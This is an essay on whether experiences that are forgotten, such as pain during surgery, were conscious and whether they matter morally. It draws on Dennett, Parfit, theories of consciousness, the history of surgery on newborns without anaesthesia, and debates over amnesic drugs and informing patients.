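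Locke argued that if Socrates has pleasures and pains while asleep that he knows nothing about when awake, the sleeping and waking Socrates are two different persons. Someone who applied this odd conclusion to surgery might say that the patient who wakes up is not the person who felt the forgotten pain, but would still concede that somebody felt it.

### Dreams as false memories

In *Dreaming* (1959), the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that having dreamed is the same as waking with the impression of having dreamed. People can have the impression of a past experience that never took place, so he concluded that dreams are not experiences. In "Are Dreams Experiences?", also in *Brainstorms*, Dennett rejects this reasoning but thinks future research could support the conclusion.

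Dennett imagines that the brain composes a story without any awareness and stores it directly in memory, like a cassette ready to play. On waking, the person "remembers" events they never lived through. His examples are dreams that seem to anticipate how they will end. He once dreamed of a long search for a neighbour's goat, and when he found her, her bleat merged with the buzz of an alarm clock that he had not used or heard for months. In an experiment, researchers woke a sleeper by dripping cold water on his back. The sleeper reported a dream about singing in an opera, in which falling debris hit the soprano and he felt water dripping on him as he bent over her.

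If the goat dream unfolded in the usual order, its plot was leading up to a sound that had not happened yet. A stored story with a suitable ending would explain this, as would coincidence or a dream that the brain put together very quickly during waking. People are also more likely to retell a dream that fits the sound of the alarm clock than one that the alarm merely interrupts.

The cassette theory is more useful for showing that a dreamer's memory cannot settle whether they experienced the dream or only acquired a memory of it, since they would remember the same thing either way. Dennett accepts that how something seems to a person now is how it is for them now, but he denies that the same rule holds for the past. A person can therefore vividly remember an experience they never had, or have no memory of one they did have.

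Dennett accepts that evidence could bear on the question. If a certain kind of brain activity always accompanied waking experience, and scientists could explain why, finding it in dreamers would support the ordinary view that dreams are experiences. The complex brain responses of volunteers dreaming under ketamine are some evidence of this kind. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, provide stronger evidence. In 1981 Stephen LaBerge and colleagues reported that lucid dreamers could make prearranged eye signals during REM sleep. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues reported that some could answer simple sums. Dennett had suggested that a lucid dream might be a stored story about knowing that one is dreaming, but a dreamer could not use a stored story to answer a new sum. Lucid dreamers may be unusual, so this does not prove that every remembered dream was an experience.

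Later in the essay Dennett proposes that experiencing something means recording it in memory, however briefly, whether or not one can recall it afterwards. He soon finds a problem with this proposal. Suppose something happens in Jones's brain at noon that makes her "remember", at 12.15, having seen a ghost at noon, although at noon she calmly carried on with what she was doing. Her brain stored something at noon, but it would be odd to say that she saw a ghost then.

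Dennett therefore adds that the event must affect whatever is controlling the person's behaviour at the time. By this test, a nightmare that makes someone cry out is an experience, but a dream that leaves the sleeper lying quietly may not be. A surgical patient who signals pain passes easily, because they keep the question in mind for a few seconds and their answer controls the hand. So even when Dennett ties experience closely to memory, he doesn't require the memory to last until the recovery room.

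### Erased, or never experienced?

In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne examined much shorter intervals in "Time and the Observer". In one example, a disc flashes on a screen, and a few hundredths of a second later a ring appears that fits closely around where the disc was. People typically report seeing only the ring. One explanation is that they consciously saw the disc, but the ring then erased it from memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Orwellian", after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite the archives. The other explanation is that the brain removed the disc before it reached consciousness. They call this "Stalinesque", after show trials in which the evidence was false from the start.

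Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that no fact makes one explanation right and the other wrong. Supporters of both expect the same reports, however quickly the researcher asks, and they can agree about every event in the brain. They disagree only about whether the disc was lost before or after it became conscious. That would be a real difference only if things became conscious at a definite point in the brain's processing. Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no such point, because different parts of the brain deal with different features of a scene at different times.

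Dennett compares this with asking when the British Empire learned that its war with the United States had ended. Diplomats signed the treaty in December 1814, but British troops fought at New Orleans two weeks later because the news had not reached them. Historians can date when each official heard, but there is no exact moment when the Empire as a whole found out. In a later paper, *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett likens consciousness to "fame in the brain". Information becomes conscious by becoming widely available to the brain's many processes, and it makes little sense to ask exactly when someone becomes famous.

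Brain recordings cannot show which of the two explanations is right without a theory of which brain activity is conscious. Gennaro describes research by Victor Lamme and colleagues on masking, in which a second image hides one that appeared roughly 40 to 110 milliseconds earlier. The hidden image still sets off a wave of activity through the visual areas and beyond, but the second image seems to suppress the feedback from higher areas to lower ones. Someone who thinks consciousness begins with feedback will say that the viewer never experienced the hidden image, while someone who thinks the first wave is enough will say that the viewer experienced it and then forgot it.

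A critic can insist that the viewer either had a flash of experience or did not, even if nobody could find out. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument is strongest in cases like the disc, where neither the viewer nor the scientist could detect the difference. It would be much less persuasive as a general rule that every fact about experience must be discoverable.

When a patient squeezes a hand and forgets it within the hour, the two explanations lead to different predictions. A patient who never experienced the pain should not be able to answer a question about it sensibly during the operation, while one who experienced it and then forgot may be able to. Patients in the forearm studies sometimes did give sensible answers, since there was time for a researcher to ask and for them to reply before they forgot.

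The argument about the disc cannot be extended to the operation in small steps. On that reasoning, if no fact separates the two explanations after a twentieth of a second, and another twentieth never makes a difference, then no fact separates them after an hour. The same reasoning would show that nobody can go bald by losing one hair at a time. There can be clear cases on either side of an unclear boundary.

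Surgical patients who moved after nonsense as well as commands could have been neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. If so, the uncertainty would come from their condition at the time and would remain even if they remembered everything perfectly.

A conscious patient whose hands are both paralysed cannot answer questions about pain, but still either feels it or doesn't. A tourniquet that lets one hand move may also make the patient somewhat more alert, but it can hardly turn an unfelt injury into a felt one.

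### Consciousness as a memory system

Perhaps the most ambitious recent theory to connect consciousness with memory comes from the neurologist Andrew Budson, the philosopher Kenneth Richman and the psychologist Elizabeth Kensinger. In *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), they argue that consciousness originally developed as part of episodic memory, which allows people to remember particular events. Episodic memory is a poor record of the past, because people forget a great deal and remember things that never happened. It works better as a way to recombine pieces of the past to plan for the future, and Budson and colleagues suggest that consciousness evolved to help with this.

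They also use the theory to explain why consciousness seems slow. In Neuroscience News' *A New Explanation for Consciousness*, Budson says we act unconsciously and consciously remember doing so about half a second later. He points out that musicians and athletes react faster than conscious thought seems to allow. A commentary, *Blurred Lines* (2023), welcomes the theory as a way to understand other puzzles about the timing of experience.

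But consciousness could be slow without being a form of memory. A perception that takes half a second to form would also arrive too late to guide a tennis player's return. If "remembering" an event only means experiencing it after a delay, the theory is less radical than it sounds.

Being conscious of an event does not require remembering it an hour later. Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, argues that consciousness is possible without episodic memory, and cites two patients with amnesia who remained conscious. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953. Clive Wearing, a musician, developed severe amnesia after a viral infection of the brain. Madan notes that Budson and colleagues agree, writing that consciousness "does not appear to be disrupted by damage to the hippocampus". Their theory allows for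 this because it also covers sensory and working memory, which hold information only briefly.

*What the functions of consciousness are* argues that meaningful experience requires memory in the sense of stored knowledge, because people have to learn what cats, pencils and sandwiches are before they can recognise them. People acquire this knowledge before the experience, so a drug that prevents new memories need not affect it.

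"Consciousness requires memory" can therefore mean several things, and the forearm cases are evidence against only some of them:

| What consciousness might require | What would refute the requirement | What the forearm patients show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquired earlier | Experience in someone with no stored knowledge | Nothing against it; they understood the words |
| Retention for about half a second | Experience that disappears faster than that | Nothing against it; they kept the question in mind |
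| Memory for several minutes | Experience that the person has lost within a minute or so | Little; most interviews took place much later |
| Recall hours or days later | One experience that the person can never recall | Strong evidence against it |

A defender of Budson's theory could still question whether these patients were conscious. A patient might understand the command and squeeze unconsciously, as a musician plays a fast passage, while the anaesthetic blocks the conscious memory that would normally follow half a second later. The theory allows this, and a squeeze alone is not enough to rule it out.

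It is less plausible for the answers about pain. A musician relies on years of practice, but these patients had to apply a new code to a question about how they felt, and that takes longer than half a second. Some volunteers on propofol could also recognise words after six seconds or more, so the drug does not always abolish brief retention. However, they had received less than surgical patients usually do, so the same may not be true in surgery.

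A later study, *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, tests the link with memory in a different way. It describes three people with severe amnesia who were awake, spoke competently and could describe what they were experiencing, yet repeatedly felt that they had "just become conscious". Wearing had the same feeling and filled his diary with announcements that he was now awake for the first time.

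The study distinguishes being conscious of something now from experiencing consciousness as a continuous stream. According to the memory theory, these patients were conscious in the moment but did not experience a continuous stream because they could not connect the present with what had just happened. A simpler possibility is that a person who finds no memories of the past few minutes may conclude that they have just woken up, even if each moment felt ordinary. With three patients, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

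On either explanation, the patients were wrong about their recent past. One could sincerely believe they had been unconscious five minutes earlier, although a doctor had been talking to them then. A surgical patient who says "I felt nothing" may be making the same mistake, but usually no one has talked with them during the missing time.

### Consciousness as a thought at the time

According to the higher-order thought theory, which Gennaro defends, a pain is conscious when the person also has a suitable thought at that moment about being in pain. That thought is usually unconscious itself and need not leave a memory. On this theory, a patient who notices and signals pain is conscious of it, even if they forget it immediately.

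Gennaro thinks anaesthesia provides evidence for the higher-order thought theory. He cites a study in which the parts of the cortex that first receive sights and sounds stayed active in people on propofol. Other studies found that anaesthetics mainly weaken the signals that higher areas send back to lower ones. If activity in the first sensory areas were enough for consciousness, he reasons, these people would have been seeing and hearing. He concludes that something else was missing, and he believes it was a higher-order thought.

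Mehta and Mashour had used similar evidence in 2013 to support a rival theory. They argued that information about the world becomes conscious when a person can use it directly to form beliefs, make plans and choose actions. They assumed that higher-order thoughts would depend especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Gennaro replies that such thoughts can occur elsewhere in the brain, and that it is hard to see how merely being available for use could make information actually conscious. Under both theories, an experience can be conscious without being remembered later. Both also predict that consciousness will disappear when an anaesthetic cuts the sensory areas off from the rest of the brain, so this finding cannot decide between them.

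The evidence also depends on assuming that unresponsive people were unconscious. Gennaro cites research in which ketamine weakened communication between the frontal and parietal areas much as propofol does. But Sarasso and colleagues' volunteers dreamed vividly on ketamine, so this weakening cannot by itself explain why people on propofol seem to experience nothing.

Gennaro could answer that ketamine leaves other feedback intact, or that dreams need less feedback. To test these answers, researchers would have to measure feedback in people on both drugs and then wake them to ask about dreams.

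## Whether forgotten pain matters

According to the moral claim, if some surgical patients feel pain and then forget it, their pain matters little or not at all. Doctors have acted on something like this claim with sedated adults, and they once did so with babies, who will remember nothing from their first weeks whatever drugs they receive. Until the 1980s, doctors operated on many newborns with a paralysing drug and little or no anaesthetic, partly because the babies would not remember it.

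### Surgery on newborns

Doctors drew two conclusions from babies' lack of memory. One was that a newborn has no earlier pains to compare a new one with, and so cannot interpret it as an adult would. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review first published in 1987, list this among the traditional reasons for doubting that newborns feel pain. The other was that a baby who did feel pain would soon forget it, so it did little harm. Both denying the pain and discounting it led doctors to give less anaesthetic. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* dates the appeal to memory to 1848, when the American Medical Association reportedly stated that newborns cannot remember a painful stimulus.

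Many doctors also argued that newborns don't feel pain because their nerves lack much of their myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey reply that adults' pain fibres have little or no myelin either, and that signals in a baby have less far to travel. The fibres that carry sensation from the thalamus to the cortex connect between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation, so even very premature babies usually have them. This removes one reason for being sure that a baby feels no pain, though it doesn't prove that the baby feels it.

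According to *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain*, doctors also feared that anaesthesia might kill a baby through low blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm or breathing failure, so they kept it to a minimum. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, reports that many cited the risks of opioids rather than any evidence that babies could not feel pain. A doctor with this worry could believe that a baby's pain mattered a great deal and still withhold the drug. Expecting the baby to forget presumably made the decision easier.

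The best figure on how often this happened comes from a 1980s report, cited in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, on surgery to tie off the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should close after birth. In that report, 77 per cent of newborns having the operation received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas. Some doctors disputed the wider accusation. In a 1991 letter, printed under the heading *Search for Relief From Pain*, the assistant director of a Californian newborn unit called it "totally baseless" to say that almost all premature babies had until recently had surgery without any anaesthetic. That claim does go further than the 77 per cent figure, which includes babies who received nitrous oxide, but the letter's writer could vouch only for babies in their own care.

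Jeffrey Lawson had this operation in 1985. IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief* reports that he was born at 26 weeks and weighed 680 grams. According to Gizmodo, his family later learned that the only drug he received was a muscle relaxant, and he died weeks after the operation. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) puts his death at five months. He was extremely premature, so his death is not evidence that the lack of anaesthetic killed him. His mother, Jill Lawson, made the case public, and the press began to report how common the practice was. Myron Yaster, an anaesthetist at Johns Hopkins, compared the practice to "roping and holding down a steer to brand it".

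### What the trials measured

Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues published the best-known trial, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All received nitrous oxide and tubocurarine, the drug that had paralysed Scott Smith, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. Adrenaline and other stress hormones stayed higher for up to 24 hours in the eight without fentanyl. These babies needed more ventilator support and had more problems with circulation and metabolism. Adding the anaesthetic gas halothane to nitrous oxide also reduced the stress response in another trial, which had 36 newborns.

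Anand and Hickey report that newborns' hormonal responses to surgery were three to five times as large as adults', though they did not last as long, possibly because the babies were so lightly anaesthetised. *Fetal Pain* credits their review with linking adequate anaesthesia to fewer deaths as well as fewer complications. The evidence on deaths was much weaker, because it was preliminary, unpublished and limited to major heart surgery.

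A rise in stress hormones doesn't prove that a baby feels pain, because the body can react to a cut even when the baby is unconscious. Anand and Hickey accept this, but argue that the reaction matters whether or not newborns are conscious. Their strongest argument for anaesthesia is therefore based on recovery. If a baby recovers better with fentanyl, doctors have a reason to give it even if the baby feels nothing or forgotten pain doesn't matter.

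Babies may also keep some trace of pain that they can never recall. In one controlled study, 90 per cent of boys showed changes in sleep and alertness for more than 22 hours after circumcision without an anaesthetic, compared with 16 per cent of uncircumcised boys. Anand and Hickey treat such lasting changes as a sign of memory. Soreness from the wound doesn't seem to fully explain them, because boys given a local anaesthetic had the same wound but were calmer and more attentive for two days, long after the anaesthetic must have worn off. Something about the operation seems to have had a lasting effect, though it could have been stress rather than memory.

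In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that newborns should receive anaesthesia for surgery under the same guidelines as other high-risk patients. Andersen credits personal stories such as the Lawsons' as much as the research for the change. It also helped that blood-oxygen monitors became routine, more anaesthetists specialised in children, and newer drugs made the work less frightening. Even so, *New techniques, new challenges* describes doctors as slow to act on the findings.

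### Parfit's two operations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that he needs a very painful operation. He cannot have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation, but the staff will give him a drug afterwards that makes him forget the operation. He wakes up in bed and asks whether he has had it yet. The nurse knows he is one of two patients but not which one. One suffered through a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will suffer through a one-hour operation later today.

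In Parfit's original case, he would hope to be the patient who has already suffered for ten hours rather than the one who will suffer for one, even though this would add nine hours of agony to his life. He expects most people to share this preference. It is less surprising in Savulescu's shorter version, where both patients need the same operation.

The patient's relief does not support the moral claim, because it comes from the pain being over, not from its being forgotten. People who remember yesterday's operation are also glad that it is behind them. The amnesia is in the story mainly to keep the patient from knowing which operation is his. If he had been able to choose a week earlier, with both operations still ahead and amnesia certain to follow either, he would surely have chosen one hour over ten. He would have had no reason to care which he got if forgotten pain did not matter.

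The preference is also much weaker when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines hearing that his mother, who lives far away, is fatally ill and will suffer for months before she dies, and then learning that she has already suffered and died. He does not think the later news would be much of a relief. A doctor deciding whether to give pain relief is in a similar position, because the suffering is another person's and it is little comfort that it will be over by tomorrow.

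In his example, Parfit assumes that yesterday's patient felt the operation. Someone who accepted the constitutive claim would have to say that this patient did not suffer. Hoping to be that patient would then be no more puzzling than hoping to have had an ordinary anaesthetic.

### The exchange over harm

Savulescu's editorial accompanied an exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2014 about patients who wake during surgery. The philosopher Walter Glannon began the exchange by arguing that any pain can harm the person who feels it, even if the harm lasts only as long as the pain. But he thinks people's reactions to pain often harm them more than the sensation does. A patient who remembers the last cut will dread the next one, so Glannon suggests that a memory-blocking drug could prevent some of the suffering.

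That would require a drug that makes people forget within seconds. Some volunteers on propofol could still recognise a word after half a minute but had forgotten it later in the day. A patient in that condition could dread the next cut throughout an operation and remember none of it that evening.

Neil Levy questioned whether pain is harmful because of how it feels. In *Intraoperative awareness*, his reply to the commentaries, Glannon (2014) describes Levy's main example, pain asymbolia. People with this rare condition, usually caused by brain damage, report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it. Levy concluded that the harm may depend more on access consciousness, meaning what the rest of the mind does with the information. Glannon answers that there is still something it is like to have such a pain. That is true, but it doesn't show that the pain is bad for someone who doesn't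 mind it. Levy's point could make some forgotten surgical pain less serious because the patient did not mind it at the time, not because they later forgot it.

The anaesthetist Andrew Davidson pointed out that the problem extends beyond rare awakenings, giving two examples that Salis and Brenna (2022) summarise in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*. Infants and people with dementia often cannot form lasting memories, so they are always in the position of someone who has taken an amnesic drug. Doctors who set a broken bone under sedation already accept some pain because they expect the patient to forget it. Two further commentaries, by Adam Kolber and Joshua Shepherd, dealt with the right to alter memory and psychological ways of reducing harm.

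Davidson's first example raises a serious problem for the moral claim. If pain hardly matters when the person will not remember it, then rough handling of a woman with severe dementia hardly matters either, provided it leaves no injury. By the same reasoning, there would be little point in giving her an enjoyable afternoon. Most people who do not worry about a forgotten endoscopy would reject both conclusions.

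It helps to separate the kinds of harm that a patient who wakes during surgery may suffer:

| Harm | When it occurs | Does forgetting prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, panic or a feeling of suffocation | During the operation | No |
| Dread of what comes next | During the operation | Only if the patient forgets within seconds |
| Stress on the heart, slower healing, infection | During the operation and the days after | No |
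| Flashbacks, fear of hospitals | Afterwards | Mostly, though some effects may not need recall |
| Not knowing what happened | Afterwards | No, forgetting causes it |

The moral claim is plausible for the flashbacks, which can amount to post-traumatic stress disorder, but it is of little use for the rest. Salis and Brenna define harm as a *lasting* fall in wellbeing below what a reasonable person would accept, though they do not go as far as the moral claim. On that definition, ten minutes of agony that left no trace would not count as harm. They add that doctors still have an ethical reason to relieve pain that does no physical damage, so the disagreement is partly about the word "harm". But a definition that leaves out the agony itself makes relying on amnesia look safer than it is.

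Savulescu asks whether past pain is still bad for a person, even if present or future pain is worse, and whether these patients should receive compensation. If a patient woke because someone forgot to turn on the anaesthetic gas, that mistake made them suffer, whether or not they remember it. If they have forgotten the pain and have no lasting distress, their compensation should be reduced for the distress but not for the pain. In practice, a patient who remembers nothing will rarely know they have grounds for a claim.

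### The case for amnesia

Amnesic drugs can spare patients memories that would trouble them for years and allow doctors to use less of other drugs. Opioids can slow a patient's breathing dangerously, whereas sedatives such as midazolam tend to have a wider margin between a useful dose and a harmful one. Salis and Brenna therefore suggest that the safest plan for a short procedure may be to give enough pain relief to protect the body from stress, plus an amnesic drug in case the patient still feels something. They think this may be the unstated justification for how doctors now sedate patients.

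They would oppose relying on amnesia without any pain relief, because untreated pain can also lead to blood clots and chronic pain, and they know of no hospital that does this. No drug only causes forgetting. Midazolam also sedates and calms people, which may make a procedure less unpleasant while it is happening.

Some patients are content to forget. In *Awake intubation creates feelings of being in a vulnerable situation*, researchers interviewed people who had been awake while a doctor put a breathing tube down their throat. One woman compared it to childbirth, saying you forget how painful it was and would do it again if you had to. But an older man said the worst part was that he remembered nothing between going to the hospital and being home again.

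Patients who are content after a procedure are not always judging what they experienced. The Psychologist notes that many people given midazolam for an endoscopy later imagine that they were unconscious, so they are approving of a procedure they believe they slept through. Their approval would mean more if they had known beforehand that they might be awake and in pain.

*Iatrogenic Torture* (2008), by the philosopher Joel Marks, describes his being offered this choice before minor skin surgery. The injection of local anaesthetic would hurt for perhaps five seconds. A sedative would not stop the pain, and sedated patients sometimes cried out, but his doctor assured him that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen." Marks replied that by this reasoning no pain in a person's life matters, since nobody remembers it after death. The doctor said that only a living person can remember or fail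 to remember anything.

The doctor's reply doesn't help with people who lose their memories while they are still alive. A man with advanced dementia may remember nothing of a painful illness in his forties, but the illness still happened. Marks declined the sedative because he feared it would only take away his ability to brace himself, as he had done during an earlier biopsy. Another patient might reasonably choose differently, but Marks is right that the patient should decide.

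Consent does not settle everything, because patients agree beforehand and express satisfaction afterwards, when nothing hurts. During the procedure, the same patient may shout at the doctor to stop. A sedated patient may be too confused to withdraw consent legally, but the shout is the best evidence anyone has of how bad the experience is, and the doctor should at least pause and consider more pain relief.

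### What the public finds acceptable

In *What do people expect of general anaesthesia?* (*British Journal of Anaesthesia*, 2017), Rowley, Boncyk and colleagues asked members of the public whether they would accept dreaming during an operation, and whether they would accept being conscious of it, with or without remembering it later. They posted the survey on their own website and on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook.

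*ConsCIOUS-3*, the plan for a later trial (Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues, 2021), reports the survey's main result, that 60 per cent of participants thought it unacceptable to be aware of events during surgery even if they could not recall them afterwards. The other 40 per cent presumably include people who were unsure as well as those who would accept it. Because participants chose to answer an online survey, the figure could be quite different for the public as a whole, and more so for patients about to have surgery.

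The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone wants only a blank memory. The figure also covers awareness in general, and someone who would accept hearing a few words and forgetting them might not accept feeling the incision. In *A survey of surgical patients' perspectives and preferences towards general anesthesia techniques*, waking in the middle of surgery was the most common worry, but this does not show whether patients feared the experience, the memory or both.

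Sanders and colleagues planned to test a way of keeping patients from waking, rather than relying on them to forget that they had. The trial was to include 52 adults aged 18 to 40. Half would receive dexmedetomidine as well as their other drugs, because propofol and anaesthetic gases may leave part of the brain's alerting system active when the breathing tube goes in. The main measure was to be the rise in the bispectral index, and hand responses were secondary, so the trial was too small to show for certain whether fewer patients were conscious.

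### Telling patients, and responding when one wakes

Patients can object to forgotten awareness only if they know about it. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's leaflet *Anaesthesia explained* describes general anaesthesia as "controlled unconsciousness during which you feel nothing". The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *You and your anaesthetic* begins by explaining that anaesthesia "stops you feeling pain". Both statements are true of most patients for most of an operation, but about one in 20 adults in the 2017 forearm study responded after intubation, and some of them signalled pain.

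The usual objection to telling patients is that it would frighten them about something unlikely. Glannon takes this seriously but thinks patients gain some control if they can say in advance what they would want. Many already worry about waking, and the patient in the British audit who knew to expect paralysis was less troubled by it than others. An anaesthetist could explain that a few people become briefly aware, that almost none remember it, and that staff who notice will speak to them and give more anaesthetic. Patients could decline the details.

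When an anaesthetist sees that a patient is awake, giving more propofol will usually end the experience and also make a lasting memory less likely, so the two aims do not conflict. Giving an amnesic drug instead of ending the pain, or after the pain is over, raises a separate ethical question. A drug given afterwards may also fail to erase the memory. Midazolam does not remove memories that have already formed, and the evidence that propofol does is mixed.

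Glannon would allow an anaesthetist to give such a drug without consent, since nobody can discuss it properly with a patient during an operation and most people would probably want it. That seems right if the drug only prevents trauma. But the patient may be the only witness to a mistake, and the drug would stop them from remembering it, which is what Dennett's informant meant by getting "off the hook". The anaesthetist should therefore record what happened and tell the patient afterwards, unless the patient has asked not to know. Glannon would let patients decide whether to take drugs that might one day erase a stored memory. He warns that they would have to decide quickly, because such drugs would work best within a few hours of the experience.

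### Pain relief when consciousness is uncertain

Babies, fetuses and unresponsive patients cannot say in advance what they would accept, and nobody can be sure what they feel. Doctors have to weigh the chance that the patient is in pain, and how bad the pain would be, against the risks of the drug. Whether the patient will remember the pain affects only how much later distress doctors should expect.

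In the 2017 forearm study, 5 of 260 patients signalled pain after intubation, or about 19 in every 1,000. Giving all 1,000 more opioid to help those 19 would expose the other 981 to extra nausea and slower breathing afterwards. This may well be worth doing if the added risk is small, because having a tube forced into the windpipe while paralysed is a terrible experience, but it would not be if the extra dose were likely to kill even one patient in 1,000. The judgement would be much the same if all 19 remembered the pain but suffered no lasting distress.

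Surgeons in the United States now perform about 1,500 operations on fetuses each year, according to *Fetal Pain*, so doctors face the old question about newborns with fetuses too, and they still face it with premature babies. Some premature babies need surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs' air sacs open, and doctors can deliver it through a thin tube while the baby breathes unaided. *New techniques, new challenges* points out that babies' experience of a tube can only be inferred from what older people report, and quotes an adult who felt they were about to suffocate. The adults in the interview study mostly found the tube tolerable, but they knew what was happening, and some remembered having their throats numbed.

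*Vikings, LISA and pain killers…*, a commentary on the surfactant technique, reports that pain-relieving drugs lower babies' pain scores but also interfere with their breathing, which can make the treatment fail. Two large centres, in Cologne and Vienna, have therefore promoted comfort without drugs, for example by reducing noise and light. People who withhold a drug for this reason still accept that the baby's pain matters, unlike those who relied on the old argument from memory. The reason would no longer apply if a drug could relieve the pain without interfering with breathing.
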